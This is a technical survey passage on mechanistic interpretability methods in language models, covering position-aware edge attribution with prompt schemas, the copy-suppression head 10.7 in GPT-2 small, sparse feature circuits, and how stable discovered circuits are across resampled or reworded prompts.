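Automated methods often avoid the problem by ignoring positions. Syed and colleagues gave each edge a single score for the whole prompt, and *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) sums each edge's attributions over the length of the sequence before averaging over prompts. Token positions then have to match only between each clean prompt and its corrupted version, not across different prompts.

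*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two errors caused by summing an edge's scores across tokens. In cancellation, an edge that scores 100 at one token and −100 at another gets a total of 0 and ranks below an edge that scores 1 everywhere. In overestimation, an edge that scores 1.5 at each of two tokens gets a total of 3 and outranks an edge that scores 2 at one token and 0 elsewhere.

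To see how common cancellation and overestimation are, they compared rankings of GPT-2 small's edges on IOI prompts. For cancellation, they compared a ranking that adds absolute scores, so that nothing can cancel, with one that adds signed scores over the positions of each prompt. For overestimation, they compared the absolute-sum ranking with a ranking by each edge's largest score at any position. As a control, they measured how much rankings made in the same way differed between subsets of the data.

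| Share of edges kept | Cancellation: edges that differ | Control | Overestimation: edges that differ | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

So about one in six of the highest-ranked edges depends on how the scores are added up. The comparison doesn't establish which ranking is right. If an edge helps at one token and hurts equally at another, removing it everywhere should change little, so a total of zero is a fair estimate of the effect. But the total doesn't show that the edge has opposite effects at the two tokens. Adding absolute values prevents this cancellation, but it makes overestimation worse and still doesn't show where an edge acts.

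Merging positions can also hide a mechanism. Bakalova and colleagues point out that an earlier circuit for in-context learning in Gemma-2 2B merged the inputs of all the examples into one node and the outputs into another, so it could not show whether one example affects how the model represents the next. With ten country–capital examples, the full model was right 88% of the time. When they kept the examples separate, a circuit in which each example contributes independently was right 41% of the time, and adding connections between neighbouring examples raised this to 80%.

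### Scoring edges at each position

Haklay and colleagues' method, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), gives every component a separate copy at each token. Edges within one token get the ordinary EAP score. Edges between tokens need a new formula, because they run through attention. A head at token t reads from an earlier token through that token's key, which affects how much attention it gets, and its value, which is the information the head copies. The head also has a query at t, which determines what it looks for. PEAP replaces one of these vectors with its counterpart from the corrupted run, recomputes the head's output, and scores the edge as

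(z*(t) − z(t)) · ∇M,

where z(t) and z*(t) are the head's outputs at t before and after the replacement, and ∇M is the gradient of the task metric with respect to that output. The calculation inside the head is exact, and only the effect on the rest of the model is an estimate.

Distinguishing edges by token position makes the graph much larger. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges when positions don't count, but about 593,000 on an average ABBA sentence from the IOI set, and Llama-3-8B has about 25.7 million. To build a circuit, Haklay and colleagues start from the output at the last token and repeatedly add the edge with the largest absolute score that leads into a component already in the circuit. Once the circuit reaches the chosen size, they delete anything with no path back to the input.

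### Schemas

In the greater-than prompts every position has the same role throughout, so the scores for each position can simply be averaged. IOI prompts vary in wording and length. Wang and colleagues handled this by picking out five single-token roles that all their templates share: the indirect object, the two mentions of the subject, the token after the first mention, and the end. Haklay and colleagues generalise this idea with a schema, an ordered list of spans that together cover the whole prompt. Their handwritten schema for ABBA sentences has nine:

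[When] [Mary] [and] [John] [went] [to the store,] [John] [gave a drink] [to]

A span can contain any number of tokens, so "war" and "Black Plague" can both fill the subject span of a greater-than sentence. The score of an edge between two spans is

g(e) = average over prompts of Σ g(e′),

where the sum runs over all token-level edges e′ from the one span to the other. The search takes place on this smaller graph. To test the circuit on a particular prompt, the researchers expand each edge again into all the token-level edges it stands for.

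Writing schemas by hand is slow and requires some idea of how the model does the task, so Haklay and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write them.

1. For each prompt, measure how strongly the output depends on each token's embedding, and mark the tokens with more than an even share of the total.
2. Show Claude three groups of five prompts with these marks, and ask for a schema for each group. Tokens that are marked in many prompts should get their own span.
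3. Ask Claude to merge the three schemas into one and apply it to the 15 prompts. Start again if it fails on 20% or more.
4. Have Claude apply the schema to every prompt in the set, one at a time, and drop the prompts where it leaves out a token or puts the spans in the wrong order.

A run passed if at least 90% of its prompts were valid, and three tries were usually enough to get a passing run. In three runs without the marks on one IOI set, 48%, 92% and 89% of the prompts were valid. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o did not meet the threshold. People who applied the same schemas by hand agreed with 82% to 100% of Claude's spans, depending on the task.

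### Circuit size and faithfulness

Haklay and colleagues tested the method on greater-than in GPT-2 small, IOI in GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, and a gender-bias task called Winobias in Llama-3-8B. They used 500 prompts to find each circuit and 500 more to evaluate it. They scored circuits by the ratio of the circuit's metric to the model's (soft faithfulness) and by how often the circuit and the model had the same top token (hard faithfulness).

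The results are plotted as curves over circuit size, which for GPT-2 ranges from around 32 edges to around 130,000. On all the tasks, position-aware circuits reached high hard faithfulness with far fewer edges than position-blind ones, and on the greater-than task the difference was orders of magnitude. Some of this difference is built in, since a position-blind circuit that includes an edge has to include it at every token. But the smaller circuit is still easier to read, because most of those copies do nothing.

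In one Winobias prompt, a doctor offers apples to a nurse "because she had too many of them", and the model has to complete a second sentence saying whom "she" refers to. The right answer is "doctor", but Llama-3-8B chose the stereotyped answer on 65% of such prompts, and the researchers kept only those. Small circuits often gave the right answer, so they were unfaithful to the model. As the circuits grew, soft faithfulness dropped sharply and then recovered. The effect was stronger when the method treated token positions separately.

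### Is the schema right?

Choosing a schema means assuming which parts of the sentence the model treats as units. In the greater-than task, Claude put all four digits of the start year into one span when it did not have the marks from step 1, whereas the handwritten schema and the one made with the marks separated the century from the last two digits. The schema with the undivided year gave less faithful circuits at small sizes and more faithful ones at large sizes. Scores within a span are still added together, so they can cancel out in a long span such as "gave a drink".

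The handwritten IOI schema extends the roles that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, so a circuit built on it partly depends on their account. This is a mild form of the circularity described in the previous section. The marks reduce this dependence because they come from the model under study. For Llama-3-8B, the automatic schemas did slightly better than the handwritten one, though an appendix reports no significant difference. The comparison doesn't include an arbitrary division into spans, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from choosing good spans rather than from using any spans at all.

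Spans must also come in the same order in every prompt. ABBA and BABA sentences therefore need separate schemas and circuits. Using one span for both names would avoid this, but it would mix the signals the researcher wants to separate.

Schemas align scores across prompts, but not a clean prompt with its corrupted partner. PEAP still takes each replacement vector from the same token position in the corrupted run, so "Siobhan" can't replace "Mary" here either. This may be why the Winobias prompts use only single-token professions. All three tasks also come from templates, so the experiments show that schemas work for prompts of different lengths, but not that they work for ordinary text, where sentences may not share a sequence of spans.

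### Other workarounds

Corrupting a prompt with random noise avoids the length problem, because the sentence stays the same, but it has the drawbacks described for factual recall. Franco and colleagues' method traces one prompt at a time without a counterfactual, though the resulting graphs are then difficult to compare. Some researchers patch only at the last token, where alignment is easy, but this gives no direct evidence about what happens earlier in the prompt.

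Bakalova and colleagues treat all the tokens of a name as a single position and add up their scores. This keeps names like "Kuala Lumpur" in the data, but replacements must still match in length, and the resulting circuit can't show how the model combines the tokens of a name.

Knocking out components at every token doesn't require a partner prompt, so researchers can use it to test findings from matched pairs on free text. Nguyen and colleagues set the outputs of about 3% of the heads to zero, using the heads their patching experiments had identified. Phi-4's accuracy on two existing logic benchmarks, ProntoQA and ProofWriter, fell to 44.6% and 29.2%, about what guessing would give with two and three possible answers. The heads found with single-letter premises therefore matter for other premises too, though the prompts kept the same symbolic notation. But performance on MMLU, a test of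 general knowledge, also fell much further than when they removed the same number of random heads. Zeroing heads at every token can show that a model needs them, but not at which tokens they act or whether they perform deduction.

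## Templates against ordinary text: a head that suppresses copying

Nearly every circuit described so far comes from templates or from matched pairs of sentences that researchers wrote. Such prompts show what a component does on those sentences, which may be only a small part of what it does in the model. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small is a good test case because researchers have studied it on both IOI templates and ordinary text and described its function very differently.

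In the IOI circuit, head 10.7 is one of the two negative name movers. It attends to "Mary" and lowers the logit of "Mary", the right answer, so on these prompts it only does harm. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, followed the head through OpenWebText, an open replication of the text OpenAI used to train GPT-2. They concluded that it has one main job, copy suppression, which takes three steps:

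1. Earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which makes other continuations, such as "war", more likely.

The IOI prompts fit this description. The name movers in layer 9 predict "Mary", and head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and suppresses it.

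### How much of the head's effect this explains

McDougall and colleagues first looked at the predictions the head improved most. To find these, they mean-ablated the head's effect and measured the change in the model's loss, its error in predicting the actual next token. The 5% of cases with the largest effect accounted for half of the head's benefit. In 80% of a sample from these cases, all three steps were visible. A token already in the text was among the ten most likely predictions before the head acted, was one of the two tokens the head attended to most, and was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most.

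They also examined the head's weights, which requires no prompts. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token's logit is among the ten it lowers most. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of" and "the". The weights also show that if the model were predicting a given token, the head would attend to that same token in 95.7% of cases.

The last test deletes everything the head does except copy suppression. For each earlier token, it keeps only the part of the head's output that lowers that token's own logit, and only if the token is among the 5% that the model predicts most strongly at that point. Averages replace the rest. The share of the head's effect that copy suppression explains is then

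1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(whole head mean-ablated),

where D is the average KL divergence from the model's normal output. Both ablations concern only the head's direct effect on the output, which accounts for most of its effect on the loss. The result was 76.9%, but other ways of measuring gave different figures.

| Measure | Share explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence (main result) | 76.9% |
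| Average change in loss | 82% |
| Average size of the change in loss, ignoring its direction | 45% |
| KL divergence, with attention recomputed from the predicted token alone | 25% |
| The same, adding related words and two fitted numbers per token | 61% |

The 45% is lower because errors in opposite directions no longer cancel. The last two rows test only when the head attends, not what it outputs. The main test uses the head's real attention weights, so it doesn't test how strongly the head attends to a token, which McDougall and colleagues say they have not explained precisely. The restrictions in the main test also preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, so a head with a different function would probably also get part of the 76.9%. Head 10.7 still scored highest. The evidence is strong for what the head does to a token once it attends to it,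 and weaker for when it attends.

### What the templates missed

Ordinary text, unlike the IOI prompts, contains many cases where copying is a mistake. In a sentence about Adobe users who "picked easy-to-guess Adobe passwords", GPT-2 small tends to predict "Adobe" again after the second "Adobe", and head 10.7 lowers that prediction. Adding more names, places or corruptions to the IOI prompts would not have revealed this benefit of suppressing copying, because the next word in every IOI sentence should be a name that has already appeared.

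The template view was still partly right. On OpenWebText, the head made the prediction worse almost as often as it made it better, and it helped only on average. It seems to make the model more cautious. Removing its direct effect turned GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident.

Copy suppression also helps explain why GPT-2 small still performs well on IOI prompts when its name movers are removed. Without them, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads suppress it less. McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head compensates for the loss of the name movers, and the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total. Negative and backup heads are separate classes in the IOI circuit, but both contribute to the recovery.

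A third kind of data supports the general account. On repeated sequences of random tokens, some heads suppress the token that came next the previous time. Across several models, heads that do this more strongly also tend to suppress names more on IOI. In GPT-2 small, head 10.7 scored highest on both measures. McDougall and colleagues take this as a warning that a component can seem to carry out a step in one task's algorithm while doing something much more general.

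### Circuits for clusters of contexts

McDougall and colleagues already knew which head to study. Finding a whole circuit in ordinary text is harder because the researcher starts with neither a behaviour nor a corrupted prompt. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) automated both parts for Pythia-70M, a very small model. Its circuits consist of sparse autoencoder features instead of heads and MLP layers.

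1. Collect next-token predictions from The Pile, a large text collection, that the model gets right with high confidence (a probability above about 90% or 74%, depending on the experiment). Leave out those where the last token and the answer have already occurred together in the context, since the model can get these right by copying.
2. Group the contexts by the model's internal activations, its gradients or both, using a method that Eric Michaud and colleagues had proposed in 2023.
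3. For each group, estimate how much setting each feature to zero would lower the probability of the actual next token. Add up the effects over token positions, average over contexts, and keep the features with large effects.

The method therefore uses zero in place of activations from the corrupted prompt, and the probability of the right token in place of the logit difference. Zero is a less arbitrary baseline for these features than for an attention head, since most features are inactive on any given token. But the method no longer isolates one difference between prompts, so any feature that helps predict the right token can enter the circuit, for instance one that indicates the text is English.

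This procedure produced thousands of circuits, and some groups mixed behaviours. In one, the next token was always "to" before a verb. The circuit contained two mechanisms, one for phrases like "They were excited to" and the other for phrases like "They asked us to", where an object comes before "to". In another group, the model continued number sequences using both general features that add one to many different numbers and narrow features that respond to a pattern such as "A3" followed by another "A".

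Marks and colleagues call the evaluation of these groups and circuits an open problem. They could measure faithfulness for subject–verb agreement because they had minimal pairs. Fewer than 100 features and error terms explained most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. Even there, they measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards, because components in earlier layers mostly handle specific words and there was no reason to expect them to work on test sentences with different words.

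Another of their experiments used human judgement of features to separate gender from profession when the two always varied together in the training data. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses in short biographies, but every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so any pair that contrasts the two classes changes both gender and profession. Their method found 67 features behind the classifier's answers, and a person removed the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while the share of answers that matched the gender of the person described fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. This works only if the features are readable, and the autoencoders left 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations unexplained.

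### Information flow routes

The method in *Information Flow Routes* uses no corrupted prompt and no ablation. It relies on the fact that each vector in the residual stream is a sum, y = z₁ + … + zₘ, and scores each input by how close it is to the total:

proximity(zⱼ) = max(‖y‖ − ‖zⱼ − y‖, 0),

importance(zⱼ) = proximity(zⱼ) / Σₖ proximity(zₖ),

where ‖·‖ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. If the inputs are the single numbers 3 and 1, the total is 4, their proximities are 3 and 1, and their importances are 0.75 and 0.25. The procedure starts from the final vector at the last token, keeps the inputs above a threshold, and repeats this for the vectors they came from. It took 5 seconds on 50 IOI prompts, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC.

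These scores measure how much an input contributes to the total and don't depend on any alternative. In the number example, if the inputs were 5 and −1, the second would get a score of zero. The method could therefore undervalue a head like 10.7, which reduces something already in the stream. It also treats attention weights as fixed, so it does not explain why a head attends where it does.

On IOI, the routes included most of the heads in the published circuit and several others that were active on nearly every prompt. The extra heads disappeared when the researchers compared these results with those on prompts with three different names. The previous token heads mattered equally for both kinds of prompt. So the method can list everything that contributes to a prediction, but finding which parts are specific to a task still requires comparing prompts. *The Same But Different* (2024), a study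 of multilingual models that uses the method alongside path patching, also notes that the method needs no minimal pairs but tends to find larger circuits with more generic components.

The method needs no templates, so the researchers could run it on 1,000 sentences of web text in Llama 2 7B. At the first full stop in a text, almost no attention head or MLP layer contributed anything in most layers, and for later tokens, that position worked much like the marker that begins a text. This would have been hard to anticipate in a template, and it happened even with the full stop in "St. Thomas", which does not end a sentence.

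The same experiments show that testing on web text alone isn't enough to identify the heads that matter. The most important heads for addition were among the least important on web text, so an average over web text would largely miss them. Other heads mattered mainly for code or for languages other than English.

### A circuit for one question

Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, look for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single prompt. They work on the original model, without autoencoders, and score edges with EAP-IG, which still requires a corrupted prompt. For multiple-choice exam questions, they keep the answer options and replace the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" The circuit should then contain the edges that connect the question to the options.

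The MIB benchmark instead changes the option labels from letters to numbers. Wu and Barez point out that this mostly finds edges that match labels, not edges that use the content of the question.

Removing the question doesn't always remove the answer. Wu and Barez scored the model by the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. On one marketing question, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 0.96 with the question and still 0.53 without it. On another, it scored 0.17 with the question and 0.39 without. Because the usual faithfulness score becomes extreme when the gap between these two numbers is small, Wu and Barez use a bounded score instead:

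NDF = 1 − min( |(L(M,q) − L(C,q)) / (L(M,q) − L(M,q′))|, 1 ),

where L is the performance score, M the model, C the circuit, q the question and q′ its corrupted version. On a third question, the model scored −0.04, the corrupted run −0.16 and the circuit 0.10. The usual formula gives a faithfulness of about 2.2, and NDF gives 0. The bounded score is steadier, but it can't repair a contrast in which the two prompts barely differ in effect.

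Gradient scores from a single prompt are also noisy. Wu and Barez therefore write nine paraphrases of each question with GPT-4o, find a circuit from each version, and keep the one that scores best on the original question. On the MMLU questions, circuits with 5,000 edges, 1.3% of the model's total, reached an average NDF of about 0.6. Circuits found from the original question alone needed about 200,000 edges to reach that level. Averaging the scores over the paraphrases did no better than using one question, perhaps because it gave less weight to edges that mattered only for the original wording.

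Picking the best of ten circuits by the same score used to measure success raises the result, and matching one number on one prompt is weak evidence about how the model reached its answer. Wu and Barez provide some controls. On astronomy questions, the best of ten random circuits stayed at about 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges. For one IOI prompt, the circuits found from the prompt, from five variants of it and from the whole dataset had 66 of 500 edges in common.

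They also tested whether better-scoring circuits were more useful, using 32 prompts where GPT-2 small strongly favoured "he" or "she" for a profession. Removing gender-related features found through the best circuits reduced the gap between the two logits by 0.81, compared with 0.23 for the worst circuits. But removing the features found through the best circuits reduced the average probability gap of 0.54 by only 0.06, so those circuits captured a small part of the bias.

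### What each kind of data can establish

Templates let researchers attribute an effect to a particular change in the prompt, as when Wang and colleagues separated the subject's position from its name. Ordinary text rarely contains pairs of sentences that differ in only one such respect. Templates also supply a known wrong answer to compare with the right one in the logit difference. Other researchers can generate the same prompts and repeat the test, as Miller and colleagues did with the IOI circuit. McDougall and colleagues themselves returned to IOI to study how later heads compensate for missing name movers, because earlier work had already identified those heads and the right answer was known.

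But even perfect results on a template cannot show that a component has no other job, as head 10.7 illustrates.

Ordinary text can show how often a component does something and whether a proposed role explains most of its effect. It can also reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test, such as the treatment of the first full stop. It is less useful for finding what caused a particular prediction, because any two passages differ in many ways. Averages over ordinary text can also mix mechanisms, as with the two ways of predicting "to", or hide rare ones, as with addition.

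Ordinary text is not a neutral sample either. Marks and colleagues kept only predictions that the model got right with high confidence. Web text, code and arithmetic also each give a different list of important heads. Researchers therefore have to specify "ordinary text" as carefully as a template. The 76.9% figure for head 10.7 was measured on OpenWebText.

Analyzing the weights avoids having to choose prompts, but it relies on simplified inputs. McDougall and colleagues' calculation assumes that each position contains information about only one token. When they applied this assumption to the earlier tokens in real text, the head's attention to the tokens that mattered most fell by a median of 0.09, from an average of 0.21. The weights show what the head could do with any token in the vocabulary, but measuring how much it does so in practice still requires real prompts.

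## How much a circuit changes when the prompts are redrawn or reworded

Automated methods often find quite different circuits when the same templates are filled with different names and places. Suppose a researcher finds one circuit with IOI templates and another with a different kind of sentence, and half of the edges differ. Before attributing this to the kind of sentence, the researcher needs to know how much two circuits differ when both come from the same templates.

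### Circuits as statistical estimates

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat circuit discovery like an opinion poll. Every edge has some average effect over all the prompts that could represent the task, and a researcher estimates that average from a limited set. The target for edge e is

μ(e) = E[ S(e, x, x′) ],

where S(e, x, x′) is the effect of patching e from the corrupted prompt x′ into the run on the clean prompt x. The method then keeps the edges with the largest estimates.

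One study measured how much an edge's effect varies between prompt pairs by patching every edge of GPT-2 small exactly, without gradient estimates, on single pairs from the greater-than and indirect object identification (IOI) tasks. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was typically about half the mean. With estimates from edge attribution patching (EAP), the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds noise of its own.

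Averaging an edge's score over many prompts removes much of the variation between them. If the score's standard deviation across prompts is half its mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts leaves a standard error of 5% of the mean. This hardly matters for an edge with a large effect, but when the cutoff falls between two edges with nearly equal scores, say 1.00 and 0.98, a 5% error will often swap their order and change which one is in the circuit.

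Méloux and colleagues measured how much circuits changed using edge overlap, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of distinct edges in the two combined. If two circuits have five edges each and share four, their overlap is 4/6, or 0.67. If they share three, it is 3/7, or 0.43. Overlap falls faster than the proportion of shared edges, so two circuits of 100 edges each with an overlap of 0.56 still share 72 edges.

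The study changed the prompts in three ways and ran EAP-IG again each time. The first, bootstrap resampling, draws a set of the original size from the original prompts with replacement, so some prompts repeat and about 37% are left out. The second generates new datasets, and the third paraphrases the prompts. The table gives the average overlap between pairs of circuits.

| Model and task | Bootstrap | New dataset | Paraphrases |
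|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| GPT-2 small, agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | Not tested |
| Llama-3.2-1B, greater-than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | Not tested |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, greater-than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, IOI | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, agreement | 0.69 | 0.77 | Not tested |
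| Average | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. The only combination of task and model that meets this threshold is agreement in GPT-2 small, where nearly every setting they tried gave a circuit with a single edge.

Oddly, repeating and omitting prompts changed the circuits more than rewording them did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with the sample while the general mechanism survives a change of wording. But the experiments may differ in some other way. On IOI, Llama-3.2-1B's bootstrap circuits disagreed with the model's answer on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for the circuits from new datasets. Resampling alone is unlikely to cause such a large difference in quality, so the table is weak evidence that rewording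 matters less than sampling.

The settings of the discovery method also affect the overlap. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two variants of EAP-IG found circuits of six and nine edges that shared one of their 14 distinct edges, an overlap of 0.07. Both circuits disagreed with the model on about 69% of prompts, so neither was a good account of it.

Some edges recur more consistently than others. Méloux and colleagues found 330 circuits for greater-than in GPT-2 small while varying several choices at once. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and seven appeared in more than 80% of them. The most frequent, at 92%, was the direct connection from MLP 10 to the output, which is also central to the circuit Hanna and colleagues found by hand. Edge overlap gives such an edge the same weight as one that barely made the cutoff, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a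 weighted measure might reveal a stable core.

### A steadier way to score edges

Wu and colleagues give separate explanations for the variation between samples of prompts and the variation between wordings. They trace part of the sampling variation to how EAP-IG computes its scores. It multiplies the average gradient along the path from the corrupted prompt to the clean one by the total change in the edge's activation. Their method, CEAP (conductance-based edge attribution patching), follows the same path step by step and multiplies each step's gradient by the change in that step:

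score = Σₖ gₖ · (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ),

where aₖ is the activation at step k and gₖ the gradient of the task metric there.

An example adapted from their proof shows how EAP-IG can rank two edges in the wrong order. Over three steps, edge A's activation rises by 1/3, 1 and 1/3, with gradients of 1, 0 and 1, so it contributes 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3 to the output. Edge B's activation rises by 1 at each step with a constant gradient of 1/3, so it contributes 1. EAP-IG multiplies each edge's total change by its average gradient, which gives A a score of 5/3 × 2/3, or about 1.11, and B a score of 1, so it ranks A above B. CEAP gives the correct scores of 2/3 and 1.

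Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks edges correctly when the output is a sum of separate branches. In a real model, later layers combine the branches, so the proof doesn't cover the whole network. They also tested CEAP on two GPT-2 and two Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. For each task, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more, but they were not consistently more faithful.

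### Different circuits for different templates

Circuits still depended on wording when they were found with a better score, CEAP. Wu and colleagues used it to find a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts for one task, written in different templates, and compared all the pairs. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two clear groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Circuits also depended on the template in IOI and greater-than, and in Pythia-160M. Franco and colleagues had seen the same dependence with a different method.

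Wu and colleagues infer that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can express a task in countless templates. They also argue that changing a model's behaviour through a task circuit is unreliable on new templates. They go further than Franco and colleagues, who proposed studying families of prompts instead.

However, even an unlimited number of templates could share a limited number of circuits. The 30 templates in the agreement experiment fell into two main groups, which may reflect grammar more than wording. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", the next verb agrees with "senators", far back in the sentence. In "The teachers the parent", where "the parent" begins a relative clause, the next verb agrees with the last word. Finlayson and colleagues had found different patterns for adjacent and separated subjects, and that distinction might explain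 some of the grouping here.

Wu and colleagues use these two sentences to show that a circuit may not transfer. The circuits have 712 and 754 edges and share about 164, an overlap of 0.126. On the second sentence, the full model favoured the right verb form by 0.12 in probability, and the sentence's own circuit favoured it by 0.07. The first sentence's circuit scored −0.22, which means it favoured the wrong form. Wu and colleagues read this as the circuit acting against its purpose. But a circuit that did nothing would also favour the wrong form, because the edges outside the circuit carried activations from the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", which calls for the other verb form. The second sentence's circuit mostly worked on the first sentence, scoring 0.26 compared with 0.35 for the full model.

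They also tested whether sparse models, whose weights are mostly zero and which tend to have smaller circuits, use one circuit for all templates. On two Python code completion tasks, the sparse models still had different circuits for different templates. Making the weights sparser raised the overlap between templates, for example from 0.36 to 0.45 on one task, but raised the overlap between the two tasks by a similar amount, so the models may have been using the same few parts for everything.

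### Consistent circuits that are not specific to the task

High overlap is not always a good sign. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured how often a circuit's parts recur across prompts and whether those parts matter more for their own task than for others. They tested five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including IOI, addition and science exam questions.

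They scored units with two gradient-based methods, EAP-IG and RelP, using either whole components (attention heads and MLP layers) or individual MLP neurons as the units. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the 10% of units with the highest scores. The task's circuit consisted of the units kept for at least half of the prompts. To test specificity, they zeroed one task's circuit and compared the drop in accuracy on that task with the average drop from zeroing the other tasks' circuits.

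| Unit and method | Median share of a prompt's circuit that recurs | Extra accuracy lost from zeroing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

The component circuits were stable from prompt to prompt, but zeroing another task's circuit harmed performance nearly as much as zeroing the task's own circuit. The neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks, but very few neurons recurred across prompts. Preliminary results with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B resembled those for neurons.

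The make-up of the circuits explains much of the first result. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, so each prompt's circuit has about 23. MLP layers made up more than 93% of the EAP-IG circuits in both Gemma models, and Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP layers. The circuit for nearly any task therefore contains most of the model's MLP layers, so the circuits must overlap heavily, and zeroing those layers would damage almost any behaviour. Li and Subramani suggest that MLP layers do general work that every task depends on.

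Li and Subramani found an average overlap of 0.56 between EAP-IG component circuits for different tasks, including pairs as unrelated as addition and science questions. For a single task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits had an overlap of only 0.23, so on this measure the choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. These results affect how to interpret earlier studies that took shared components as evidence that two tasks share an algorithm.

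### Many circuits from the same prompts

Sampling noise would shrink with enough prompts. It is a different problem if several circuits explain the same prompts equally well, because more data of the same kind would not single one out. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports a deliberate search for such alternatives in GPT-2 small. The researchers trained a mask that keeps or removes each edge, then trained another with a penalty for reusing edges from the earlier circuit. The penalty is

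(1/|E|) · Σ σ(lₑ), summed over the edges e of the earlier circuit,

where |E| is the number of edges in the model and σ(lₑ) is roughly the probability that the new mask keeps edge e.

Two circuits found on IOI, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both chose the right name on every prompt. They shared only 96 of the 2,351 distinct edges between them, an overlap of 4.1%, which the paper describes as close to chance. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges, so the overlap was about twice what chance predicts, but still very small. In 20 runs without the penalty, only 20 edges appeared in every circuit, though appearing in all 20 is a strict requirement.

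Other methods were also sensitive to choices that should not matter. Replacing only the names in IOI prompts changed EAP's circuits. Changing the order in which ACDC visited the heads within each layer produced circuits that shared 174 of 608 edges.

These results depend on a lenient test. A circuit passes if it gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, whatever else it predicts, and the main experiments replace removed edges with zeros. A stricter test leaves fewer alternative circuits. When the researchers used a different pruning method and required the circuit to match the model's whole output distribution, the lowest overlap between IOI circuits was 0.34, compared with 0.064 when they scored only the task.

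The most extreme circuit in the paper has three edges and gets 86.7% of IOI prompts right. It runs from the input to the first MLP layer, then to head 10.7, then to the output. Head 10.7 is the copy-suppression head, which lowers the logit of the right answer in the full model. With its other inputs set to zero, the head can't attend selectively and probably spreads its attention over the sentence. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower the logit of "John" more. If so, the way this circuit gets the right answer is little help in understanding how GPT-2 small does the task.

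When the prompt set mixed ABBA and BABA sentences, searches that excluded the three edges failed to find a good circuit, so the edges seemed indispensable. When the researchers searched on each name order separately, they found sparse circuits that worked without those edges. The edges had seemed to form a core partly because the prompt set combined the two name orders.

The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. The number of subsets of edges is enormous, and the output is approximately a sum of the edges' contributions, so many different subsets will add up to nearly the same result. If the right answer leads by a clear margin, all of these subsets will produce it. This shows that many subsets are sufficient, but not that the model relies on each of them when it runs normally.

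### What a stability guarantee covers

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a partial remedy for sampling noise that works with any discovery method.

1. Make many thinned copies of the prompt set, 1,000 in their experiments, by deleting each prompt with probability p.
2. Find a circuit on each copy.
3. Keep an edge if it appears in more than a proportion τ of the circuits, for example 95%, after allowing for sampling error. Rule it out if it is absent from more than that proportion. Otherwise make no decision and leave it out.

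They prove, with 99.9% confidence, that the decision on every edge they kept or ruled out stays the same after up to r changes to the prompt set, where a change adds, removes or replaces one prompt, and

r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p ⌋.

If thinning deletes a changed prompt, that prompt can't affect the circuit. Thinning deletes all r changed prompts with probability pʳ, so the changes can lower an edge's frequency by at most 1 − pʳ. An edge whose frequency started above τ therefore stays above one half as long as pʳ is at least 1.5 − τ.

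With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, r is 1. To reach r = 59 with the same τ, the thinning has to delete 99% of the prompts, which leaves about ten from a set of 1,000. A bootstrap sample of 1,000 prompts omits about 370 of them, so even a guarantee with r = 59 doesn't cover the kind of resampling that Méloux and colleagues did.

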